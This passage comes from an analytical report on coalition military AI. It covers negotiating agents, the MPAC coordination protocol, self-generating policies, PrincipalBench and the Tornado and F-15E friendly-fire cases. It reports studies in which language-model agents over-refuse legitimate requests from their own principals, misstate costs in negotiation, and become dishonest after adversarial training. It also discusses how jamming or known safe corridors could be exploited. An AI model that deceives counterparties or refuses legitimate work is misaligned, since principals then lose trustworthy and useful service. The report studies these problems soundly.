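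Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept more than one standard. Before punishing a partner, such an agent checks whether the partner is following another standard on its list and, if so, picks again from the list. Making one member of the failing pair flexible raised its score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which member it was. In the simpler (4, 1) game, pairs failed only when their lists had no standard in common.

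But a partner can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts both X and Y will end up with Y whenever its partner accepts only Y. Ally B therefore has a reason to send an agent that accepts only Y, but if Ally A sends one that accepts only X, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues prove that designers cannot fully escape this problem. Suppose neither side can gain by abandoning X when both follow it, and the same is true of Y. If Ally A then insists on X and Ally B on Y, neither can get more than the worse of its two agreed payoffs, which in the port example is 2 for Ally A and 1 for Ally B. An agent built to do better than this against every partner can be exploited.

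These were small games, and the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly. Governments rarely know how much an ally values an airfield, and the ally has reasons not to tell them.

### Can language models bargain their way out?

Unlike the agents in the 2021 experiments, agents can now discuss a disagreement in ordinary language. Later studies, mostly of buying and selling, suggest that language models reach agreements easily but that these agreements are not especially good. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks. In 21.2% of them, Claude reached an outcome that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's agreements were both efficient in this sense and fair.

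Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that AI agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. The opening positions largely determined the final agreement. If two allied staffs left a dispute to such agents, the result might depend on whose agent made the first offer.

Agents can also reach a good total in different ways. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and language models could finish with similar totals, even though people made concessions because they wanted to be fair and the models accepted most offers. A government would not want its rules on force negotiated by an agent that accepts most offers.

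Allies also cannot assume that statements by each other's agents are true. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 in which one side made a false claim about costs. Sonnet also tried to accept some offers that would have left it worse off, although it knew its own costs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes counting how often an agent misstates its preferences in a way that changes the outcome in its favour. Allies could run that test on each other's negotiating agents during exercises.

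None of these experiments involved military staffs, and the models are improving quickly. For now, though, governments would do better to negotiate the important rules themselves before an operation and leave smaller matters, such as who uses a road first, to their agents.

### A protocol for agents with different principals

Even governments that have agreed on rules need a way to notice when two plans clash. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), published in April, sets out a set of messages for this purpose, called the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination protocol. Existing standards let an agent use tools, or let one agent delegate work to others under a single authority. MPAC is for agents whose principals have no authority over one another.

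Suppose Ally A's agent plans to jam radio signals in a valley at 14:00, and Ally B's agent plans to fly a radio-controlled drone there at the same time. Under MPAC, each agent identifies itself to a coordinator, a program that relays messages and keeps them in order. Before acting, each agent declares its aim, the resources it will use, the priority and an expiry time. The coordinator compares the declarations and, if they overlap, sends both agents a report that gives the type of conflict, its severity and who is involved.

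Each agent can acknowledge, accept or dispute the report. If the agents cannot agree, they can escalate the conflict to an arbiter, who may be a person. The coordinator rejects rulings from anyone without the authority to make them. If nobody resolves the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resources and blocks new changes to them.

The messages that report a conflict, resolve it or carry out a change also record what information the sender had at the time and on whose behalf it acted. Allies have good reason to want these records. After the Hawija strike, for example, the Dutch had trouble establishing what their own bombs had done.

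Qian and colleagues ran seven demonstrations, none of them military. In one, two Claude agents wanted to edit the same files, one to fix a security flaw and the other to remove duplicated code. Each separately concluded that the security fix should go first. In another, agents planning a holiday for three family members settled a dispute over camping or a hotel by choosing one night of each. In a third, a dispute went to an arbiter, which was also a Claude model. These demonstrations show that the messages work, but agents built on the same model may agree more easily than agents from different countries would.

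The researchers also timed three agents reviewing connected pieces of code. The job took 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. However, without MPAC they had to work one after another, so much of the time saved came from the agents working at the same time. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they timed only one run of each kind.

A military version would need several changes. The coordinator finds overlaps by comparing the resources that agents list. If Ally A's agent listed a radio frequency and Ally B's listed the airspace, the coordinator would miss the clash over the valley. The design also relies on a single, honest coordinator and only partly protects against participants who lie. MPAC lets a group require permission before each action, and weapons would need that setting because a missile strike can't be reversed.

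The freeze is the most serious difficulty. Leaving a disputed file alone is usually harmless, but if agents freeze while disputing who should stop an incoming missile, the missile gets through. MPAC's rules also bar agents from changing shared resources if they lose contact with the coordinator, so an enemy could halt joint action by jamming the link. Governments would have to choose a different default for defence, which would reopen the original disagreement.

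### Software that writes its own rules

Conditions may change too fast for governments to write a rule for every clash. Researchers have considered this problem for coalitions since at least 2000. Around then, AIAI's *CoAX* planned to compare several ways of controlling coalition agents, including markets, fixed policies and a central authority. A later British and American research programme, DAIS, tried letting devices generate their own policies within limits that people set.

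In *Generative Policies for Coalition Systems*, Bertino, Russo and colleagues describe how a device can generate its own policies. People supply a grammar, which defines every policy the device can express, and constraints that rule some of those policies out. For a supply convoy, the grammar might allow policies of the form "take this route at this time with this many escorts", and a national constraint might forbid routes past a hospital. The device is then given examples of acceptable and unacceptable policies. It searches for logical rules that permit all the acceptable ones and none of the others, and uses these rules to generate policies for the conditions it encounters. People can read these rules more easily than they can interpret a neural network.

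*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (2019) describes how a device can also generate new policies during an operation, when a new partner joins the coalition or an existing one supplies data or an AI model. A convoy could then adjust when a fourth country joined, without waiting for a programmer.

Bertino and colleagues tested their method on decisions about who may use computer files, not on real convoys. The software learned some policies correctly, but others were too narrow or too broad. One policy didn't properly specify whom it covered. Another treated "not applicable" as a decision, although the only valid decisions were to permit or deny access. A similar error in a weapon's rules could turn approval for one attack into permission to attack a whole class of targets. Constraints written by people would prevent only the errors those people had anticipated.

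DAIS's *Policy Generation for Edge Devices in Coalitions* describes a demonstration in which devices in unfamiliar surroundings learned how to behave from other devices nearby. In a coalition, those nearby devices may belong to an ally with looser rules. If a drone's own government had left a prohibition out of the drone's rules, the drone could adopt the ally's practice without that government's approval. DAIS's *Answer Set Grammar for Efficient Generation of Policies in Coalition Environments* describes the underlying method as validated in a laboratory and ready for tests in a real environment.

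A less ambitious use of software is to help people negotiate within their own rules. Kollingbaum, Giampapa and colleagues tested this in *Policy-driven Planning in Coalitions*, a study funded by the US Army's research laboratory and the British defence ministry. In each of 30 teams, one person planned for a relief organisation that was evacuating wounded civilians, and the other planned for a military force that could provide escorts. Each person had their own rules about what to do and what to reveal. Ten teams had no help, ten had a "critic" that warned planners before they broke a rule but let them continue, and ten had a "censor" that deleted forbidden parts of their messages.

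Without help, participants broke rules 7 to 10 times each on average. The censor enforced the rules best: only 3 of its 20 users got around it, once each. But plans made with the censor cost the most, and the relief planners who used it were the most distracted from treating the wounded quickly. It also checked only messages, so forbidden steps could still enter a plan. Of the participants who used the critic, 60% felt they had to override a warning to finish their plan. One person treated every casualty on the first day without breaking any rule, after the critic intervened 13 times.

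The participants were paid volunteers who had at most two hours, including the briefing. Still, the experiment suggests that software should notify both allies when it blocks something. Otherwise, a planner who doesn't know that a rule has removed half a message won't know to ask for an exception, and may keep planning around help that won't arrive.

### Whose side is the agent on?

An agent that negotiates for a government has to keep some of that government's secrets. It must also answer reasonable requests, or nobody could work with it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test of whether language models can do both. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle customers' phone disputes.

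The test contains 75 scenarios. In each, a principal gives the agent a task and private information, and another party then tries to extract secrets or concessions. In one example, an agent sells a car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and will accept no less than $12,000. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to pressure, or hints that the owner is desperate to sell. It also fails if it refuses a legitimate request from the owner, such as summarising the owner's notes, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

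Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the scenarios, each with three sets of instructions, and repeated the test five times. Their "harm" rate counts both betrayals and unjustified refusals.

| Models | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.1 | 19.5% or less |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.3% |

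The three worst models failed mainly by refusing too much. Together they failed to carry out a legitimate request in 67% of cases and leaked a secret in 3%. The nine best models failed to carry out a legitimate request in 14% of cases and leaked a secret in 12%. A government that checked only for leaks would therefore have preferred the three worst models.

Telling the models to be more loyal had mixed results. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, including one to treat the other party as a stranger whose urgency is a negotiating tactic. In a single run, the rules cut the harm rate of Qwen3-32B from 25% to 12% but raised that of GPT-5 mini from 44% to 76%. Some agents mistook their own principals for the other party and began to refuse them. Labelling each message with its intended reader reduced these refusals from 9 in 12 to 3 in 12.

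Li and Shi also trained small models to be more loyal. They repeated the training, added data and tried reinforcement learning, but no version combined few leaks with few unjustified refusals. They conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit, which seems too strong because most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. But they also point to a similar trade-off at Anthropic, which found that training Claude Opus 4.7 to resist adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam.

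The other parties in PrincipalBench were language models with scripted personalities, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The more important difference for coalitions is that an ally is neither an opponent nor a principal. When an ally's agent reports that a missile will land in three minutes, the urgency is real, but an agent following the seven rules might dismiss it as a tactic.

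An agent's loyalty to its government can obstruct a joint task even when the agent behaves exactly as intended. Suppose the strict ally from the earlier example, which attacks only targets scored above 0.95, keeps that threshold secret. The permissive ally's agent relies on the strict ally's battery to stop a drone scored at 0.90, and the limit becomes apparent only when the battery doesn't fire. If the strict ally's agent had revealed the threshold, the partner could have used another battery, but an enemy who obtained the message would have known what score its drones had to stay below.

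The agent could instead say only whether it will take a particular target, without giving a reason. This protects the threshold only briefly. If the threshold is one of 50 possible values, six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. The strict ally can limit the damage by telling only allies it trusts, but it cannot cooperate closely for months and expect its partners to learn nothing about its rules.

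### Four rules for a clash

Governments that cannot agree on when to fire may still agree on who decides. Suppose a contact scored at 0.90 is flying towards a town. The permissive ally requires a score of 0.80 to fire, the strict ally 0.95, and the town's own country 0.85. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | If only the permissive ally has a battery in range | If only the strict ally has a battery in range |
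|---|---|---|
| The strictest rule wins | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| The weapon's owner decides | Fire | Hold fire |
| The territory's commander decides | Fire | Fire, against the owner's rule |
| No action without agreement | Hold fire unless the strict ally consents | Hold fire unless the strict ally consents |

Applying the strictest rule is fast and easy to program, and it keeps every government out of attacks it considers wrong. But it forbids more shots as the coalition grows. If each country's rules independently forbid one lawful shot in ten, five countries together forbid 41%, and twelve forbid 72%. Real rules overlap, so the true figures would be lower. Even so, a town could go undefended because of the rule of a country with no people or weapons nearby.

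If the weapon's owner decides, each government keeps the control that a red card gives it, but the town's safety depends on which ally's battery happens to be nearby. The ally with the most permissive rules would also do more of the shooting and take more of the blame for mistakes, which could lead its voters to question why the other allies are there.

A territorial commander usually has the best claim to weigh the danger to the town against the danger from falling debris, and can decide faster than several governments. But in the right-hand column, the commander would order the strict ally's crew to break its national rule, and few governments would allow that. The commander's authority may also be brief. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour crosses a 60-kilometre strip of territory in four minutes, and then someone else takes charge. No country's territorial commander has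 authority over international waters.

Unlike a mechanical rule, requiring agreement gives allies a chance to persuade one another. An ally with strict rules might consent to a shot after seeing another image. This works well for planned strikes on buildings, but against a missile, one slow reply can block the shot. If five governments each have an independent 90% chance of answering within two minutes, all five will answer in time only 59% of the time.

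A coalition could combine these rules. The weapon's owner could decide whether to fire, and the territory's commander could forbid a shot but not compel one. Countries could give permission in advance for emergencies, such as a missile heading for a town, while planned attacks would wait until every country involved agreed. The strict ally could still refuse to defend a neighbour, so its partners should know beforehand which towns depend on its batteries and move other batteries to cover them.

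Refusals should also come early. A headquarters could offer the target to one battery at a time and treat 20 seconds of silence as a refusal. Three silent batteries would then use up one minute of a three-minute warning. If there isn't time even for that, the allies can fall back on defending separate national sectors, though a drone flying along the boundary may slip between them.

### Why an ally might misstate its limits

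Each rule gives governments a reason to misrepresent what they can accept. If the strictest rule wins, a government can control its allies' attacks by claiming to be stricter than it is. If the weapon's owner decides, a government that wants to avoid risk can invent a caveat and leave the dangerous work to others. A territorial commander might exaggerate the evidence to get a reluctant ally to fire. When everyone must agree, an ally can pretend to object and ask for something in return for dropping the objection.

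A fairer formula does not remove the problem. In the port example, Ally B could triple its stated benefits, so that the benefits to Allies A and B appeared to be (4, 3) under plan X and (2, 6) under plan Y. An agent that maximised the total would then switch to Y, which Ally B prefers. If the agent instead chose the plan that was best for the worse-off ally, Ally A could divide its own stated benefits by four. The benefits would then appear to be (1, 1) under X and (0.5, 2) under Y, and the agent would switch to X, which Ally A prefers.

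This trick doesn't work on Nash's standard, because multiplying all of one side's figures by the same amount doesn't change which product is larger. But the standard measures gains from what each side would get without an agreement, so lying about that amount can change the result. If Ally B falsely claimed that it could earn 1 point alone, its gain under X would be zero, and Y would have the larger product.

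Economists have studied such problems for decades. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, want AI developers to borrow the economists' solutions, which include monitoring, screening and payments that reward honesty. A warranty, for example, makes a seller's claim about a used car more believable, because honouring it would be expensive if the claim were false. Rauba and colleagues are writing about a supervising agent and its subordinates, whereas a coalition has no supervisor that can fine a government.

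Allies could still discourage false limits. A country that declares a caveat could contribute something else, such as tanker aircraft or medical units, so that it could not use the caveat to avoid danger without giving anything in return. Governments could also register their limits in writing before an operation, and a body they all trust could later compare those limits with what each force did. A country that said it could never fire below 0.95, but did so whenever its own troops were at risk, would then have to explain the difference. The comparison would have to allow for self-defence, and for governments that honestly change their minds during a war.

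## Whether allied friendly fire comes from missing information or different rules

Allies sometimes shoot down each other's aircraft by mistake. These accidents help test the remedies because both governments wanted the aircraft to return safely. Common standards or a shared system might have prevented an accident if better information would have led the crew to hold fire under the same rule. The allies also needed a better rule if a different one would have led the crew to hold fire with the information it already had. Some accidents may meet both conditions.

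In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. A British inquiry explained the loss of the Tornado in detail, but the Kuwaiti case remains largely unexplained. The Patriot system was older automation that applied criteria people had chosen, and no public evidence links AI to the Kuwaiti case.

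### How a Tornado became a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the second of two RAF Tornados began descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A US Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which could examine the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries.

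The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, was coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The symbol came from a computer that identified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

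The crew had followed their rules of engagement. Patriot was used in this war to stop ballistic missiles and had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against an anti-radiation missile. The inquiry concluded that the self-defence rules did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

IFF should have prevented the mistake. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Tornado's Mode 4 had worked when ground staff checked it before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during its flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The RAF had procedures for returning with a broken IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the fault. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not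 loaded the Mode 1 codes.

Some of the battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. It thought this isolation might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get. The late shipment may therefore have weakened both the link to headquarters and access to the codes, two safeguards that would have looked independent.

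Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats but not Iraq's, and had not practised spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British parliament that no single cause was to blame.

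### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board puts at 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes the analyst Victoria Samson, who found 23 Iraqi launches documented in an Army report. Counting all 23 would still leave about 1,800 friendly flights per missile.

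There are so many friendly aircraft that even an accurate system's alarms are usually false. This table uses invented error rates for a hypothetical system that detects all nine missiles but sometimes mistakes a friendly flight for one.

| Friendly flights that cause a false alarm | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Real missiles detected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
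| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 96% |

A system that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights still produces more than four false alarms for every correct one. The permissive ally from the earlier example, which fires above a probability of 0.80, would need a system that mistakes no more than about one in 18,000 friendly flights for hostile ones. The strict ally, with its threshold of 0.95, would need that error rate to be no more than about one in 87,000.

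One flight may pass several Patriot batteries. The U.S. Army (2004) counted 54 American and allied batteries in eight countries. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two false alarms.

By the same arithmetic, an unanswered IFF query is weak evidence of a missile. If IFF failed on 5% of friendly flights, there would be 2,050 silent friendly flights compared with nine missiles, so a silent contact would have less than a 0.5% chance of being a missile. The board said that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, and that this was no surprise because many training exercises had shown the same problem.

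Requiring both silence and a suspicious flight path before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms. If one silent friendly flight in 1,000 also flies like a missile, only about two false alarms remain. With nine real missiles, about 81% of alarms would be correct, so the permissive ally would fire while the strict ally would hold.

But the nine missiles were ballistic, whereas the computer had reported an anti-radiation missile. The board's summary mentions no anti-radiation missile fired at a Patriot battery. If Iraq had fired only one during the war, the chance that such an alarm was real would fall from 81% to 33%, and both allies should hold fire. The chance would be even lower near an airfield, where friendly aircraft descend all day. If one silent flight in 50 there looked like a missile, about 2% of alarms would be real.

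The crew's trust in Patriot would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. If an enemy fired 20 missiles in an hour while only 30 friendly aircraft were in the air, and the system raised one false alarm per 1,000 friendly flights, nearly every alarm would be real. A crew that stopped to question each one could die. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require Patriot to operate largely automatically, but objected that conditions in Iraq in 2003 were very different.

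A battery could learn most of this without a live connection. The coalition's air headquarters knew roughly how many friendly aircraft would fly, and intelligence staff had estimated which missiles Iraq had. Allies could send both estimates to every battery before the fighting started and update them each day by whatever radio was available.

### Would a data link have saved the Tornado?

The right information, if it had arrived in time, would probably have kept the crew from shooting down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew would then have held fire without any change to their rules.

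A working radio would not have guaranteed this. According to the Defense Science Board, people tended to assume that American air defence systems routinely shared data and matched their radar tracks, but the links and software to do so did not exist. Two radars can report the same aircraft in slightly different places, and software then has to work out whether the reports show one aircraft or two. If the software had got this wrong, the crew might have seen a friendly Tornado on the screen with a hostile missile beside it.

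Narrower criteria would have addressed the problem more directly. If the computer had checked only for missiles Iraq was likely to have, it might never have shown the symbol, and the crew would have had no reason to fire. But an unexpected missile, perhaps one Iraq had bought secretly, might then have got through. The RAF's inquiry could recommend accepting that risk more easily than could the American commanders whose soldiers would have faced it.

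Requiring a person to approve the shot would not by itself have prevented it, because people did approve it. They had the same symbol and the same lack of an IFF reply as the computer, and had learned to trust both. An officer at battalion headquarters with a separate source of information might have stopped them, but they couldn't have consulted one within a minute without the communications equipment they lacked.

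An agreed rule for uncertain contacts could have worked without a link. For example, batteries might have waited before firing at anything descending along a published route to a friendly base. The Tornado was already following the published speed and height for its return. But a safe corridor protects an aircraft only if missile crews also treat it as safe, and the planners who wrote those procedures had not taken account of where the Patriots were or which areas their missiles covered.

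Such a rule also has risks, because an enemy who discovered the corridor could send missiles along it, and a real missile would get closer to the battery with every second of waiting. Allies could reasonably disagree about how many seconds to allow, but this accident can be explained without such a disagreement, since Britain and the United States both wanted the Tornado to land. The battery crew lacked information and applied a rule that suited neither Iraq's weapons nor the number of friendly aircraft overhead. Fixing either the information or the rule would probably have saved the aircraft.

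### What changed afterwards

The RAF inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should come on for any IFF failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations.

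With these British changes, the crew would have known about the fault and could have used the procedures for it. The criteria, rules of engagement and training were American, and Britain could only ask its liaison officers at CENTCOM to follow up. The two countries at least shared evidence freely, unlike in the later dispute over Mosul.

The US Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing data better between air defence systems, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended new displays, software and training to give operators more control. SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon still had to do more to limit the risk of friendly fire. The board expected Patriot's planned successor, which European companies were helping to develop, to be better connected, but not to fully replace Patriot until about 2015.

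Giving operators more control makes sense only if they also get new evidence or training. Otherwise, a crew with more authority would still see the same misleading symbol and have one minute to question it.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The facts of the 2026 case are much less certain. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that three F-15Es went down at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March (07:03 on 2 March in Kuwait) after Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly fired on them during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and its defence ministry had reported it before CENTCOM did, according to Jennings (2026), in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire’, crews eject*.

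The statement's phrase "air defenses" did not specify the weapon. Many people took it to mean ground-launched missiles, but fighters can also defend airspace. A day later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The story relied on three people familiar with initial reports, and Rogoway (2026), who relayed it in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible*, said he could not confirm it. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a more cautious account from *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, whose sources believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired.

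The visible damage fits this version. A video showed one F-15E spinning down with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. Rogoway thought the damage and the survival of all six crew members suggested small missiles fired from behind, though he did not rule out a ground launch. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the American crews may have had no warning before the explosions.

In June, Naylor (2026), drawing on current and former US Air Force officials, also reported in *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot the jets down. The repeated reports make this account likely, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests because several may rest on the same early assessment. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* reports that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defence ministry has publicly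 confirmed which weapon or aircraft was involved.

Iran gave its own version on 17 June, when state television interviewed three men with hidden faces who said they were pilots. They claimed to have flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait in radio silence, less than 50 feet above the ground, and bombed the US Army's Camp Buehring. They said the raid confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the American jets. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports the interview and describes the *Journal*'s account of the F/A-18 as uncorroborated.

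The interview adds little support, because the story of the Kuwaiti fighter had been public for three months and Iran had an obvious interest in taking credit. The men also placed their raid on the second day of the war, 1 March, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of 2 March, local time. Still, CENTCOM confirmed in its first statement that Iranian aircraft took part in the attacks, so it is plausible that a real intrusion led to the mistake.

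Neither government appears to have published an investigation. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in September that the inquiry was continuing and the reasons for the misidentification remained unclear. The 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still relied on CENTCOM's March statement for its entry on the three jets. The service works from open sources and has no access to classified damage assessments, as Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) notes, so a secret report may exist.

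No public evidence links Maven or any other AI system to the Kuwaiti decision to fire, although the US military was using Maven to help strike targets in Iran at the time of the shootdown. Commentary that suggests a link is conjecture.

### What could have protected the F-15Es?

The allies already had some connections for sharing data, but these did not prevent the accident. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) relays CENTCOM's statement that the United States had built a regional network of partner access and air defence networks before the war. Public accounts do not establish whether the Kuwaiti fighter was connected to such a network, what its pilot could see, or whether the F-15Es answered an IFF query. The link may have been missing, or the pilot may have misread correct information.

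If the press accounts are right, a person was already in the aircraft that fired. A second person might have helped, such as a ground controller who had the American flight plans and had to approve each shot at a crewed aircraft. But that controller would have needed a radio link and time while drones were crossing the border. One Iranian drone hit a base and killed six Americans.

A stricter standard of proof might have saved some of the jets even if the first identification was wrong. Suppose a pilot mistakes one friendly jet in 100 for an enemy. He would misidentify all three jets only once in a million times if he judged each one independently, but once in 100 if he applied his first judgement to the whole formation. So if one pilot did shoot down all three F-15Es, he is much more likely to have made one mistake about the group than three separate mistakes. A rule requiring a new identification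 before each shot could have limited the loss to one aircraft, provided there was time between the shots.

A real intrusion makes such a mistake easier to make. Suppose a controller warns that two of the 40 fast jets over Kuwait are Iranian. Before looking, a pilot should consider any one jet 19 times as likely to be friendly as hostile. If he then sees something 20 times as likely to come from an Iranian jet as from a friendly one, the chance that the jet is Iranian rises to only about 51%. On a normal day, with no Iranian jets expected, he would probably have dismissed the same sighting.

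An agreed rule for uncertain contacts could have prevented the accident. The rule could have let Kuwaiti pilots hunting drones fire freely at slow targets but required a controller's approval to attack anything as fast as a fighter. American jets could also have flown around the area where the Kuwaitis were hunting. Either measure would probably have worked if the accident happened as the press described, and neither depends on perfect data. But if Iranian F-5s really did fly in low and silent, the wait for approval would have given them extra time to bomb Camp Buehring.

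Nobody has published the Kuwaiti rules of engagement, so there is no way to tell whether they were looser than American ones. It is therefore too early to conclude from this case either that shared data would have been enough to prevent the friendly fire or that the allies' rules clashed.

### Why learning systems may fail differently

The RAF inquiry could identify the broad missile criteria as a cause because people had programmed them into Patriot, and other people could tighten them. A system that learns from examples may contain no explicit criteria, so investigators might know that it had classified a Tornado as a missile but be unable to find the part of the model responsible. Their work could be easier in another respect because, if they had the radar recording, they could run the model on it thousands of times with slightly different speeds or angles of descent, which they cannot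 do with a crew's decision.

Machine learning would not remove the base-rate problem either. A model trained on a war like the one in 2003 would have 41,000 examples of friendly flights and nine of missiles. It could be right 99.98% of the time by never raising an alarm. Developers would have to penalise missed missiles heavily, add simulated ones, or both. If they simulated every missile on the world market, the model could learn threat criteria as broad as those that led to the Tornado being shot down.

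Neither accident involved two national AI systems exchanging conclusions. The only exchange between the Patriot battery and the Tornado was a coded query that went unanswered. The cases therefore provide no evidence on whether one ally's model would accept another's label too readily, or count the same evidence twice. The lesson about crews who trust a machine is more likely to apply to AI systems, because it concerns people. A more accurate model might make the problem worse, since its operators would see fewer false alarms and get less practice at spotting them.

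The cases also cannot be used to estimate how often such systems fail, because they are known only through crashes. Nobody has published a count of the friendly aircraft that a computer misclassified but a crew did not fire on. Without that count, researchers cannot compare the error rates of people, older automation and learning systems. Allies could start collecting it in exercises by recording every time a system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, whether or not anyone would have fired.

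## Whether shared principles hold when allied policies diverge

The friendly-fire cases could not show whether allied governments want different behaviour from their weapons, because every government involved wanted the aircraft to land safely. The answer affects the remedies, because common standards and agreed procedures are much easier to write if allies want nearly the same behaviour. Published national policies are the obvious place to check, although they are only indirect evidence of what a force does.

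### Five countries' wording

The most detailed text is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, told a symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision (The Washington Times, 2024).

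The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input. A drone that looks for any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, because the operator has specified only a class of targets and the drone selects the individual tank. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The main exception is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other equipment, even though these are the cases where people have the least time to intervene.

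Two of the directive's definitions matter for coalitions. Under the first, reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean minimising risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon thus treats a missed threat as a harm, as under the threshold rule. The second defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets of "U.S. military operations". A strike that an American commander intends is therefore not an unintended engagement, even if a Dutch ally would have refused it.

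Britain's main policy statement on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this can be either real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A 2024 British directive added internal rules on dependable AI and required each part of the defence ministry to name a senior officer responsible for it.

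France distinguishes full from partial autonomy. Florence Parly, then defence minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee accepted partially autonomous weapons, provided that commanders set the limits of the mission. The parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 rejected lethal weapons removed entirely from human control, and the Dutch government has long insisted on "meaningful human control". In 2022, during UN talks on autonomous weapons, all three countries signed a joint paper proposing to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and to regulate the rest.

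Hardly any government plans to build a weapon that no human controls, so the European ban prohibits few weapons that the American directive would allow. Any disagreements concern weapons that people control only loosely.

### A drone that loses its link

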